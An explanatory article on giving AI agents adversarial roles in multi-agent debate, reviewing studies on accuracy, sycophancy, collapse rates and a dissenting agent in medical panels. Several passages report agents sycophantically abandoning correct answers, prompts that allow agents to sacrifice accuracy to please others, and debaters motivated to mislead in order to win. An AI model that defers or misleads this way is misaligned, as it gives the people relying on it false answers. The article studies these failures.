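# Assigning Adversarial Roles to AI Agents to Bring Out Disagreement

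## What adversarial roles are and what they are for

In multi-agent debate, several AI agents work on the same question and read one another's answers before the group settles on a result. Each agent is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, prompted to act or answer as one member of the group. As with committees and peer review, the hope is that one member will catch what another missed, but groups of agents often agree too soon for that to happen. Designers have responded by prompting some agents to object, whatever those agents would have answered on their own, and often prompting another agent to decide. Telling an agent which function to perform is called role assignment, and roles whose function is to oppose are called adversarial roles.

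An agent told to object will usually find something to object to, so assigning adversarial roles produces disagreement over sound work as well as faulty work. Anyone who uses these roles needs to know how many real faults they reveal and how much of the disagreement exists only because an agent was told to object.

### Debate among peers

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) gave none of their agents a special role. Three copies of the same model, an early 2023 version of GPT-3.5, answered each question separately. A program then pasted the other two answers into each agent's prompt, along with a request for an updated answer. Most of the experiments ran for two rounds.

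On 100 arithmetic problems, a single agent got 67.0% right, a majority vote among agents that never saw each other's work got 69.0%, and debate got 81.8%. On 100 grade-school word problems, the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%, but the gap between voting and debate was about the size of the reported margins of error. Reading each other's answers and revising clearly helped more than extra attempts on arithmetic, but it is uncertain whether it did on word problems. Du and colleagues also found cases in which every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still ended with the right one, which no vote could have produced.

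They also noticed that the agents were rather "agreeable", and suspected that this came from training models to follow instructions and satisfy human raters. Agents held on to their own solutions longer when the prompt offered the other answers as "additional advice" than when it asked for a response "based off" them, and the longer debates ended in better answers. When a group converged on a wrong answer, its members affirmed it confidently and pointed out that everyone else agreed. This is false consensus, which is agreement without the evidence to justify it. Although it looks like confirmation, agreement among three copies of one model is weak evidence because they share the same blind spots.

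In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies containing 151 distinct debate designs and found that 81.5% of the designs still used copies of one model for all the agents. They also warn that agents with a common persona (the background, temperament or stance that a prompt gives an agent) tend to converge early and make the same errors.

### Two sides and a judge

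Du and colleagues' agents could disagree but were not required to. Liang and colleagues (2023) introduced that requirement in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*. They were addressing a flaw in self-reflection, the practice of asking a single model to review and improve its own answer. They argued that once a model is confident in an answer, further reflection produces no new thoughts, even if the answer is wrong. They called this degeneration of thought and proposed giving the model an opponent to correct it.

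Their design has two debaters and a judge. An affirmative debater gives its view, then a negative debater responds under the instruction "You disagree with the affirmative side's points. Provide your reasons and answer." A preamble tells both that they need not fully agree, since the aim is to find the correct answer. After each round, the judge decides whether either debater has given the correct solution. If so, the debate ends. If not, it continues for up to three rounds in total, after which the judge must extract an answer from the debate.

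In one of their test questions, a circle rolls once around the outside of another circle with three times its radius, and the task is to find how many turns the small circle makes. Dividing the larger circumference by the smaller gives three, and a model that reflected on this answer confirmed it. The negative debater objected that the small circle also turns once by travelling around the large one, which makes four, and the judge accepted the correction.

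On 200 such counter-intuitive questions, GPT-3.5 scored 26.0% alone, 27.5% with self-reflection, 29.5% with a vote over several samples and 37.0% with debate. GPT-4 scored 51.0% without debate. In a second test, the models translated Chinese sentences containing an ambiguous word, and human raters scored the translations out of five. Debate raised GPT-3.5's score from 3.14 to 3.78, above GPT-4's 3.41. On the counter-intuitive questions, debate generated about two and a half times as much text as one step-by-step answer.

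Liang and colleagues also varied how much the debaters were told to disagree, using four instructions that ranged from agreeing on every point to disagreeing on every point. The instruction to disagree on every point produced a disagreement level of 0.988 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a more moderate instruction produced the best translations. The researchers guess that debaters who may never concede focus on winning the argument and lose sight of the truth. Translations also got worse when the debate continued after the judge would have stopped it.

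Researchers have never agreed on what "debate" covers. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having AI systems argue before human judges to check whether powerful systems are safe, and Du and colleagues cite this proposal as the work closest to their own. Among designs that involve only agents, Motger and colleagues found some definitions that require a common final answer, some that do not, and some that require a judge. These differences matter when someone claims that "debate works", because a group of polite peers and a pair of committed opponents can fail in opposite ways.

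### Challenger, critic and arbiter

Most adversarial setups use some mix of three roles. The names vary from paper to paper, but the roles differ in what each agent sees, what it has to produce and when it may stop.

A challenger argues against a position. It sees the proposal, usually with the reasoning behind it and the earlier exchanges, and it must produce arguments on the other side. It has no right to stop by agreeing, so the debate ends for it only when the rounds run out or another agent calls a halt. A short prompt for the role might run:

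> Below is the team's proposal. Argue against it as strongly as you can, and do not concede the main point. Finish with the answer you would put in its place.

The last sentence of that prompt is optional but useful, because a challenger that must name its own answer gives others something to check. Without that requirement, it can keep objecting at no risk. Some designs go further and fix the answer in advance. Motger and colleagues describe a system in which one debater defends the correct answer to a question and the other defends the most tempting wrong one. They also describe a courtroom format for detecting fake news in which prosecution and defence swap sides between rounds. They regard an assigned stance as a practical way to bring out counterarguments, but add that it can impose conflict on a task that does not naturally need it.

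A critic looks for faults in a particular piece of work. It needs the work and the standard the work has to meet, such as the original question, a specification or test results. It lists the faults it finds, ideally with the location of each, and the list may be empty. It can stop after one pass or check revisions until it finds no more faults.

> Check this solution against the problem statement. List each error and quote the step where it occurs. If you find no errors, write "no errors found" and stop.

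A critic, unlike a challenger, is allowed to find nothing wrong. A designer can easily remove this permission by accident. Shortening the prompt to "list the errors in this solution" implies that there are errors, which turns the critic into something close to a challenger. One-way criticism, in which whoever produced the work never replies, also falls outside Motger and colleagues' definition of debate, although it is one of the most common ways to use an opposing agent.

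An arbiter sees the proposal and the objections, in full or in summary, and must produce a verdict or a final answer. In Liang and colleagues' design, only the arbiter can end the debate early. Many papers call this agent a judge, and 38.4% of the designs that Motger and colleagues counted include one.

> Read the proposal and the objections. State which objections hold and why, then give the final answer. If the question is still open, ask for one more round.

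An arbiter is the natural remedy for a challenger that never concedes, but it can favor one side. Across 200 items, Liang and colleagues' judge chose the negative side 104 times and the affirmative 87 times when every agent ran on GPT-3.5, and 124 times to 67 when every agent ran on GPT-4. Liang and colleagues consider this a good sign, because the test items tend to lead the first speaker into a mistake that the opponent can correct. That probably explains part of the difference. But the debaters always spoke in the same order, so a judge biased toward the later speaker, or toward whoever objects, would also have chosen the negative side more often. The counts alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

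### The devil's advocate in human groups

Assigned dissent is much older than language models. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth tells some of its history in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In 1587 the Catholic Church appointed an official, the devil's advocate, to argue against each candidate for sainthood, for example by claiming that the candidate's miracles were frauds. The Church dropped the traditional office in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the journalist Christopher Hitchens to make the case against her. Unlike an assigned opponent, Hitchens believed that case and had publicly called her a fraud.

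Management researchers recommended the technique for business decisions, and early results supported them. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summarise past research as showing that groups perform better with a devil's advocate than when they rely on expert advice without conflict. The same held for dialectical inquiry, in which the opponent also proposes a counter-plan. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report that a 1990 review by Schwenk similarly concluded that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not.

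Those comparisons set an advocate against no opposition, whereas Nemeth compared an advocate with a person who sincerely disagrees. In an experiment begun in 1998, four people sat at a table behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. Everyone favoured a low sum. Each participant then read messages that appeared to come from the other three but that the experimenters had written beforehand. In some groups, one of the three argued for a high sum because that was her opinion, and in others because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. The arguments were word for word the same. Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Nemeth recounts that those who had faced the sincere dissenter produced more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced the advocate produced more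 thoughts defending the view they already held.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether the advocate failed only because nobody knew what she really thought. They used a management problem and a new measure, the number and quality of the solutions that participants proposed. They compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of advocate: one whose own view was unknown, one known to disagree with her assigned side, and one known to agree with it. The sincere dissenter outperformed all three, even the advocate known to agree with her assigned side. That advocate held the same view as the dissenter and used an identical script, and the only difference was that the experimenter had asked her to play the role.

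Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found a similar result for a different outcome, the tendency of groups that decide early to look for information that supports their decision. Real differences of opinion among the members reduced this tendency more than a devil's advocate did. Neither result contradicts the earlier research, because an advocate can be better than nothing and still be a poor substitute for someone who really disagrees.

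Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people know an advocate is acting, and there is little point in arguing with someone who is pretending. Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, cite work in which advocates argued superficially for things they did not believe, and other work in which colleagues came to dislike them for it. These difficulties have led researchers to propose giving the role to a machine, which has no standing in the group to lose.

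Some evidence suggests that people respond to a machine in that position. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, put a GPT-4o devil's advocate into the chats of twelve four-person groups, where it posted a counterargument after about every eight messages. On a seven-point scale, satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 to 5.89, while participants' sense that they could speak safely did not change significantly. Higher satisfaction is weak evidence that the groups chose better, and the experiment did not score their decisions for correctness. Han and Martelaro came a little closer to Nemeth's question in a study of 45 design students. Students who faced objections from an AI agent reconsidered their proposals more than those who simply reviewed their own work, even though they knew a machine had generated the objections. But so did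 students who only read instructions on how to think about opposing interests, and no group faced a sincere human critic.

It is unclear how much of this applies to groups made up entirely of language models. Nemeth's participants reacted to a label, because the words they read were the same in every condition. An agent in a debate has only the text in its prompt. If that text does not reveal that the opponent is playing a part, the agent has no label to react to, and the most obvious explanation for the human finding does not apply. The worry about superficial arguments does not depend on a label. A model told to attack an answer it would itself have given may write a weaker attack than a model that had arrived at a different answer. Experiments on models are needed to test this.

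### Counting what a role catches

Suppose a critic reviews 1,000 outputs, 100 of which contain a fault. It flags 80 of the faulty outputs and 180 of the sound ones.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of faulty outputs that the critic flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that it flags, here 180 of 900, or 20%. Precision is the share of flags that point to a real fault, here 80 of 260, or 31%. More than two-thirds of the flags are wrong, even though the critic judges 80% of both faulty and sound outputs correctly, because sound outputs outnumber faulty ones nine to one.

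With *b* for the base rate (the share of outputs that are faulty), *D* for the detection rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate, the general relation is

precision = *bD* / (*bD* + (1 − *b*)*F*).

A critic that objects to everything has *D* = 1 and *F* = 1, and the formula reduces to *b*. It detects every fault, but only 10% of its flags are right, the same share expected from flagging outputs at random. A detection rate alone is therefore not enough to show whether an adversarial role works. The critic's objections are informative only to the extent that *D* exceeds *F*.

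Precision also depends on how much of the reviewed work is faulty. Suppose the same critic flags 80% of faulty outputs and 20% of sound ones. If half the outputs are faulty, 80% of its flags are right, but if only one in a hundred is faulty, about 4% are. A role can therefore do well on a set of hard problems, where faults are common, and still raise mostly false alarms in daily use, where they are rare.

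In Liang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5 alone got 74% of the counter-intuitive questions wrong, so an opponent that rejected every first answer would have been right about three times in four. These were ideal conditions for an agent told to disagree. On simple addition and subtraction problems, the model answering step by step was already right 87.3% of the time, so the same opponent would have been right only about once in eight times. Debate still raised accuracy to 92.1%, so either the judge or the negative debater's own working was evidently separating good objections from bad ones. The final accuracy does not show how many bad objections were raised. Measuring that requires counting the objections raised to work already known to be sound.

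Counting also requires a rule for what makes a flag correct. In another of Liang and colleagues' examples, Alice walks up a hill at 1 metre per second and down it at 3, and the affirmative debater gives her average speed as 2. The negative debater objects that nobody can average the speeds this way without knowing the distance. It is right to reject the answer but wrong about the reason, because the distance cancels out and the average is 1.5 whatever the length of the hill. This objection counts as a detection under a loose rule, but not under a strict one that requires the critic to identify the actual fault. The loose rule inflates the score of any agent that objects often, since some of its objections will be to faulty work by luck.

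### Correct objections and sincere ones

A reader can ask whether an objection is correct and whether the objecting agent's own answer supports it. An agent's "own answer" is the one it gives when asked separately, without being told to take a side, so the term needs no theory of what a model believes. If an agent argues for B in the debate but answers A when asked alone, its own answer does not support its disagreement, and the disagreement is insincere in that limited sense.

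The two questions are independent of each other, which gives four cases.

| | The agent's own answer supports the objection | The agent's own answer does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| **The objection is correct** | Real disagreement about a real fault | A real fault, found by an agent that is only playing a part |
| **The objection is wrong** | An honest mistake about sound work | An objection to sound work that the agent would not itself stand behind |

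False disagreement is disagreement that the role produces and that is false about the work (the bottom row), about the agent's position (the right-hand column), or both (the bottom right-hand cell). The honest mistake at the bottom left is harder to classify because an agent without a role can make it too. It counts as a product of the role only if it becomes rarer when the same agent reviews the same work without the order to object.

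An insincere objection can be correct, and Liang and colleagues' design depends on this. Their debaters were usually copies of one model, set to give its most likely answer each time. If the negative debater had received only the question, it would very probably have given the same answer as its opponent. It disagreed at first only because it was instructed to, but on the rolling circles problem its disagreement still led to the right answer. In Alice's case, the negative debater objected first and worked out the answer, 1.5, only on a later turn.

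Whether insincere disagreement does harm depends on what the disagreement is for. When an objection names a fault that others can verify, such as a slip in a proof or a program that crashes, they can check it and ignore the motive. But people also read disagreement as a sign of how uncertain a question is, and then the motive matters a great deal. Du and colleagues found that copies of a model tended to give different answers when the model was unsure, and that agents were hard to talk out of answers that all the copies shared. They suggested that how easily an agent is persuaded might indicate its confidence. Once a prompt tells one copy to dissent regardless, a split in the group no longer reliably shows that the model is unsure, and anyone who wants to know has to ask each agent separately for its own answer.

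## Debaters set on a scale from agreeable to contrary

A prompt can set how readily an agent agrees, not just whether it has orders to object. Liang and colleagues' results with four such instructions suggested that a moderate setting works better than an extreme one. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, tried a finer scale and varied it separately for each debater and for the judge.

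Yao and colleagues were concerned about sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing too readily, which researchers usually study in conversations where the model echoes a user's opinions. Between agents, they define it as putting harmony with the others ahead of one's own job in the debate. A sycophantic debater gives up a correct answer to match a wrong one. A sycophantic judge endorses an answer because it sounds polished, without working through the question.

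### Eight levels of agreement

The scale consists of eight system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before any question. At level 1, the "troublemaker" puts accuracy first even if that means disagreeing, and is told, "Do not adjust your views simply to please others." At level 3, the agent should be diplomatic while giving accurate information. At level 5, it looks for common ground and keeps its information "generally accurate". At level 8, the "peacemaker" mainly aims to please the other agents, even if it has to "compromise factual accuracy". The judge has a parallel set of eight prompts.

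The name "troublemaker" is misleading because Level 1 permits disagreement but never requires it. An agent at that level should say so if it finds the other answer correct, which makes it much closer to a critic than to a challenger. No level on the scale tells an agent to disagree whatever the other side says, as Liang and colleagues told their negative debater to do. The experiment therefore measures the harm done by deference much better than it measures the value of opposition.

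Moving from level 1 to level 8 also changes two things at once, making an agent more deferential and giving it permission to be wrong. Since a system prompt applies from the first answer onward, a peacemaker might do worse on a question before it has read anything from its partner. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) makes a related criticism, that this and similar studies lack controls to separate the effect of a prompt's structure from the effect of what the other agents wrote.

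Yao and colleagues ran the debaters with and without a judge. The design without a judge followed Du and colleagues' debate among peers, and the group's answer came from a vote or some other way of combining the results. In the design with a judge, the debaters got the same prompts, but another agent read the debate and picked one of their answers, and could not supply its own. Debates ran for five rounds in both designs.

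The models were Qwen3-32B, with extended reasoning switched off, and Llama 3.3 70B. Both are much weaker than the strongest models of 2026. The two models answered two sets of multiple-choice questions: CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, and a random sample of 1,000 questions from MMLU Pro, a harder test covering many subjects.

### What counts as a collapse

The main measure besides accuracy is the disagreement collapse rate. It covers only questions on which the agents initially disagree and at least one is right. The rate is the share of those questions on which at least one agent does not end with the correct answer.

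Suppose two agents start with different answers to 40 questions, and exactly one of them is right each time. If 25 of the debates end with both agents right, the other 15 count as collapses, and the collapse rate is 15/40, or 37.5%. Suppose the correct agent gave in during nine of those 15 debates, but in the other six it kept its answer to the end and its partner would not move. Those six still count as collapses, even though the correct agent behaved as level 1 requires. A group can lower its rate by making correct agents firmer or by making mistaken agents easier to persuade, and the rate alone does not distinguish between the two.

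With three agents, the rate can count a correct majority answer as a collapse, because the group isn't unanimous if two agents are right throughout and the third never agrees with them. A judge always makes a single final decision, so lasting disagreement no longer counts, and the rate becomes the share of these questions that the judge gets wrong. A judge that chose at random between one right answer and one wrong answer would have a rate of 50%. A drop in the rate after adding a judge is therefore partly a change in what the rate measures.

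Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, use "collapse" more narrowly, to mean a debate that turns a correct majority into a wrong one. They call the reverse a correction and count it separately. Under their definition, the three agents in the example above have preserved a correct answer. In 6,925 debates on MMLU-Pro questions, each among three copies of the same model, they found 253 collapses. Keeping the first majority answer every time would have prevented 251 of these, but also 804 corrections.

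That is a strong reason not to treat every change of mind as weakness. Li and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B changed their answers during debate at almost the same rate (0.705 and 0.726), but Sonnet's changes were more often in the right direction. Sonnet groups lost only 2.15% of their initially correct majorities, compared with 8.46% for Llama groups.

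### Debate with no instruction about agreement

Yao and colleagues first ran the debates without any of the eight prompts. They report the following accuracies for pairs of agents, with the collapse rate in brackets. For a mixed pair, the single-agent figure is the better model's.

| Questions | Pair | One agent | Debate without a judge | Debate with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Two Qwen | 85.50% | 83.62% (81.71%) | 86.65% (41.27%) |
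| CommonsenseQA | Two Llama | 85.01% | 83.70% (86.36%) | 85.25% (41.18%) |
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen and Llama | 85.50% | 81.00% (80.41%) | 86.49% (35.51%) |
| MMLU Pro | Two Qwen | 66.46% | 66.60% (62.67%) | 71.10% (45.78%) |
| MMLU Pro | Two Llama | 62.90% | 62.00% (62.14%) | 65.60% (36.84%) |
| MMLU Pro | Qwen and Llama | 66.46% | 65.80% (55.31%) | 72.30% (41.59%) |

Two Llama agents on CommonsenseQA have the highest collapse rate, 86.36%, but they score only 1.3 points below a single Llama. Both can be true because the agents usually start with the same answer, and the collapse rate excludes those questions. On MMLU Pro, only about a tenth of all questions began with a useful disagreement and failed to end in correct agreement. A high collapse rate therefore indicates that the group wastes most of its chances to learn from disagreement, but it may have few of them.

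It is also unclear how the scoring treated pairs that never agreed. Two agents with different answers have no majority, so the tie-breaking rule could partly explain why pairs scored lower than a single agent.

Adding a third agent improved accuracy considerably on the harder questions. Three Qwen agents without a judge scored 72.10% on MMLU Pro, against 66.60% for two, and their collapse rate was 31.66%. Yao and colleagues credit this to greater resistance to sycophancy. A simpler possible explanation is that three answers allow a majority vote, which can improve accuracy even without debate. They compare their groups with single agents but not with a vote among agents that never saw each other's work, so we can't tell from the table which explanation is right.

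A lower collapse rate does not always go with better answers. On CommonsenseQA, a group of two Qwen agents and one Llama agent with a judge had the highest collapse rate of any judged group (59.09%) but also tied for the highest accuracy (86.65%).

To connect collapse with sycophancy, Yao and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-mini, score each agent's sycophancy from 0 (independent reasoning) to 100 (pure echo). Across the CommonsenseQA settings, debaters with higher scores abandoned correct answers more often, with a correlation of 0.902. This correlation is less impressive because the two measures overlap. GPT-5-mini had to judge whether an agent changed its response to match the others without independent reasoning, so an agent that drops a correct answer for a partner's is likely to raise both its sycophancy score and the collapse rate. For judges, the correlation was weaker, at 0.639.

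### Mixing agreeable and independent debaters

Each debater can be set to one of the eight levels or given no instruction, so two copies of the same model can form 45 different pairings, and a Qwen and a Llama can form 81. Yao and colleagues tested every pairing without a judge. Accuracies on CommonsenseQA ranged as follows.

| Pair | Worst pairing | No instruction | Best pairing | Best single agent |
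|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 81.98% | 83.62% | 83.87% | 85.50% |
| Qwen and Llama | 78.95% | 81.00% | 82.06% | 85.50% |

The Qwen pair scored lowest when both agents were peacemakers, and the worst pairings elsewhere also typically included highly agreeable debaters. Compared with no instruction, the worst setting lowered the score by 1.6 points for two Qwen agents and 2.1 points for the mixed pair of Qwen and Llama, while the best setting raised it by only 0.25 and 1.1 points. The agreeableness levels mattered more on MMLU Pro, where the largest gap between the best and worst settings was 5.9 points, again for the mixed pair.

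Agents instructed to please each other make a group perform worse, which is unsurprising when their instructions allow them to sacrifice accuracy. Asking agents to be independent helped only a little. On CommonsenseQA, even the best pairing of Qwen and Llama scored 3.4 points below a single Qwen without debate.

Yao and colleagues conclude that the best groups combine peacemakers with troublemakers, because someone has to be willing to adopt a better answer. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. In their results, Qwen paired with Llama did best on CommonsenseQA when both were troublemakers. A group of one Llama and two Qwen agents did best with one peacemaker and two troublemakers. But if levels 1 to 4 count as independent and 5 to 8 as agreeable, about half of all pairings and nearly three-quarters of all groups of three contain both kinds, so a mixed group would often come first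 even if the levels made no difference.

Some of the best pairing's lead is also luck, because it was picked from 81 after the results were in, and Yao and colleagues give no margins of error for these differences. A fair test would run the winning pairing on new questions. Without that test, avoiding a group of peacemakers is a much safer recommendation than seeking out any particular mixture.

Other attempts to reduce agents' sycophancy through instructions have also had modest results. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) told agents they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it. They based this on research showing that people's partisan bias on factual questions shrinks when they can earn money for being right. The agents, running on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, did not become significantly less likely to switch from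 a correct answer to a wrong one, and in many cases they switched more often. Debate also lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA for every combination of models tested, for example from 63.0% to 58.6% for three Llama agents. Yao and colleagues likewise found losses for pairs without a judge.

A more recent test found almost no effect in either direction. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared an anti-sycophantic instruction, no special instruction and a sycophantic one, using GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 on 126 difficult science questions. All six combinations of model and instruction produced 84 to 86 correct answers. The debate procedure differed from Yao and colleagues' and the sample was small, but a large benefit from telling agents to be less agreeable should have been visible.

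Yao and colleagues also found that sycophancy grew as debates went on, and they recommend stopping after two or three rounds. This may help a little, but debates would still include the first round of discussion, when 149 of the 253 collapses that Li and colleagues recorded began.

### An agreeable judge

Yao and colleagues also moved only the judge through the eight levels, leaving the debaters without special instructions. Accuracy hardly changed. On CommonsenseQA, a group with one Llama debater, one Qwen debater and a judge stayed at around 86% to 87% at every level, as did a group with a second Qwen debater. Results on MMLU Pro were similarly steady, and Qwen was usually a slightly better judge than Llama. Yao and colleagues take the steady accuracy as a sign that designs with a judge are robust, and suggest giving the judge a moderate or fixed level.

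The result may be due more to the judge's task. A level 8 judge has to please the debaters and validate their arguments, but it cannot agree with both when their answers differ. The instruction doesn't indicate which debater to favour, so the judge must choose on some other basis, most obviously its reading of the arguments. When the debaters already agree, the judge has only one answer to choose from, so its temperament cannot matter. Instructing the judge to side with the more confident debater, or with the last one to speak, would be a harder test.

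*The Social Laboratory* (2025) reports that in debates between two contrarian agents, replacing a neutral moderator with a consensus-builder measurably improved the outcome. The debaters reported about the same confidence and mental effort under both moderators. Yao and colleagues' judge had the narrower job of choosing between finished answers. Other experiments on judges vary the judge's model and available evidence as well as its manner.

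### An earlier test on medical questions

Two years before Yao and colleagues' experiment, *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) found that more agreement could make debate much better. Its experiments mainly used GPT-3.5, so the scores are of historical interest, but the contrast with the later experiment is useful.

They compared several debate designs with methods that involve no debate. One of the designs was Liang and colleagues', with the affirmative debater renamed the "angel" and the negative debater the "devil". On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam, this design came last. The best scores in the first version of the work, which Smit, Duckworth and colleagues (2023) published as *Are we going MAD?*, and in the revised version were:

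| Method on MedQA | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Angel, devil and judge | 51% | 58% |
| Single agent | 56% | 60% |
| Debate among peers, after Du and colleagues | 61% | 64% |
| Medprompt, a method without debate | not included | 65% |

Smit and colleagues found that, averaged over all their question sets, the final answer from the angel, devil and judge was less accurate than the angel's first answer. They attributed this to the devil, which contradicted the angel even when the angel was right.

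Smit and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt: "you should agree with the other agents X% of the time". Each debate concerns a single question, so an agent cannot follow the percentage literally. The sentence works as a rough instruction about how agreeable to be, and it did change how often the agents agreed in the first round. On 376 of the medical questions, adjusting the number improved the devil's design by about 15% and debate among peers by about 5%, while a third design barely responded. They then ran the devil's design at 90% agreement on all of MedQA. It went from last place to first, ahead of Medprompt, though they show the new score only as a point on a graph.

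The pattern reversed on Liang and colleagues' counter-intuitive questions, where strong disagreement worked better. Smit and colleagues, like Liang and colleagues, point to the way these questions lead the first speaker to a wrong answer, but the number of available answers probably mattered too. Smit and colleagues gave each question two possible answers, so an opponent that always picks the other one is right whenever the first speaker is wrong. MedQA offers four answers, so when the first speaker is wrong, an opponent that chose at random among the other three would be right only a third of the time.

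The advantage of 90% agreement carried over to GPT-4 on MedQA but not to Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model. Since the best setting changed with both the questions and the model, there is little reason to adopt 90% as a general rule.

Smit and colleagues improved medical answers by asking for more agreement, while Yao and colleagues found that the most agreeable groups did worst. These results are compatible because the two scales start from different places. In Smit and colleagues' design, the devil at the contrary end objects to whatever it hears, so asking for more agreement lets it accept a correct answer. Yao and colleagues' agents can already do that at level 1, and asking them for more agreement takes away their reason to reject a wrong answer. Both results fit the view that a debater should disagree when its own reading of the question supports doing so, and neither supports the claim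 that more opposition is better in general.

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for failures at both ends of the scale. Agents competing from opposed positions have a reason to mislead because their goal is to win, while agents seeking consensus filter out disagreements that carry useful information. The paper proposes that agents instead contribute truthful information to a common effort. This approach consistently did better than both kinds of debate in the paper's tests, which included finding errors.

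## A dissenting agent in a medical panel

A designer who wants more disagreement can add one agent whose job is to dissent and leave most of the group unchanged. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Silence is Not Consensus*, using panels of AI specialists that answer clinical exam questions. They named the dissenter the Catfish Agent, after the idea that a catfish keeps sardines in a tank alive by making them move. The agent is meant to speak only when the panel needs it, and only as forcefully as the panel's level of agreement warrants.

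### Silent agreement

The Catfish Agent is meant to counter what Wang and colleagues call silent agreement, in which a panel settles on a diagnosis without debating it or exploring alternatives. Each agent in such a panel plays a specialist, gives a first answer and may then comment on the others' answers. If nobody comments, the panel still produces a diagnosis. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the specialists gave different first answers and then said nothing more, so silent agreement doesn't always mean that the agents agreed.

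They measured it by calculating how often a panel reached its answer silently, both across all questions and among those it got wrong. They did this for their own system and two earlier ones, MedAgents and MDAgents, using difficult questions from MedQA and from PubMedQA, a set based on biomedical research papers.

| System | Questions | Silent, all questions | Silent, wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
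| MedAgents | MedQA | 64.0% | 61.9% |
| MedAgents | PubMedQA | 89.0% | 90.7% |
| MDAgents | MedQA | 61.0% | 68.1% |
| MDAgents | PubMedQA | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| With the Catfish Agent | MedQA | 17.0% | 18.0% |
| With the Catfish Agent | PubMedQA | 11.0% | 14.3% |

Silence was clearly common in the earlier systems, but the evidence that it caused their errors is weak. Wang and colleagues attribute most of these systems' failures to silence, but the two columns nearly match, as they would if silence had nothing to do with errors. MedAgents was slightly less likely to be wrong on MedQA when its agents stayed silent. Wang and colleagues report a statistically significant link between silence and accuracy for both systems, but the gap is more than about three points only for MDAgents on MedQA.

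The drop in silence is also unsurprising, since the panel now included an agent whose job is to speak up. But agents can talk more without checking more. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, used an automated auditor to examine 14,400 cases from six medical systems. Agents repeated their initial views instead of re-examining the evidence in 98.42% of cases, and a wrong consensus suppressed a correct minority view in 5.11%. The auditor was somewhat too strict, with 48 false alarms against six missed failures on 400 judgments that doctors also made.

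### The two controls

The first control is the difficulty of the case. A moderator, the panel's arbiter, rates each question as basic, intermediate or advanced, and the rating determines how much freedom the Catfish Agent has.

For a basic question, the moderator drafts an answer without a panel. The Catfish Agent reads the reasoning and comments if it finds a meaningful problem, and the moderator then decides.

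On an intermediate question, the moderator recruits a group of specialists and assigns the Catfish Agent a specialty too. The others answer independently and then take turns responding to one another. The Catfish Agent watches for contradictions, missed diagnoses and weak justifications, and challenges any it finds from the perspective of its specialty. The discussion ends after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if the panel has converged and two challenges in a row produce no real divergence.

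For advanced questions, several teams work in sequence, each passing its report to the next. The Catfish Agent can move between teams and choose its own identity, such as a senior oncologist with more than 20 years of experience, and the team members must respond to its challenges. The invented seniority is a risk because a team might defer to the title without checking the argument. Zhu and colleagues found that panels gave a role's authority undue weight in 28.76% of cases.

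The second control is tone. When agents start to converge on thin evidence, the Catfish Agent should ask mild, reflective questions. When they reach a conclusion without solid support, it should press them with targeted questions. When they agree quickly and uncritically, it should challenge them outright. Wang and colleagues give no numerical thresholds for these situations. In their transcripts, the agent decides whether to intervene and names its own tone.

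### A suspected clot in the lung

One of the basic questions is about a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant and recently returned from a trip across the United States. She is short of breath and has chest pain that worsens when she breathes in. The task is to choose the best next test from options that include a CT scan of the lung's arteries and a V/Q scan, which compares air flow and blood flow in the lungs.

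The moderator suspected a blood clot and chose the CT scan. The Catfish Agent decided to intervene, objected that the moderator had overlooked the pregnancy, and recommended the V/Q scan because it would expose the fetus to less radiation. The moderator switched to the V/Q scan, which Wang and colleagues count as the correct answer.

The objection led to the right answer, but its central criticism, that the moderator had overlooked the pregnancy, was false. The moderator's first answer mentioned radiation during pregnancy as a reason to consider a V/Q scan, then gave reasons for preferring CT. The objection added little to what the moderator had already considered, and the moderator may have changed its answer mainly because another agent disagreed.

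Other evidence suggests that this can happen. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) examined how often models gave in to other agents' wrong answers, and how much a dissenter who named the correct answer helped them resist. A dissenter who stated its disagreement and the answer without giving reasons provided 80–90% of the benefit of one who argued the case. Unsupported dissent could plausibly also do a lot to move models toward a wrong answer.

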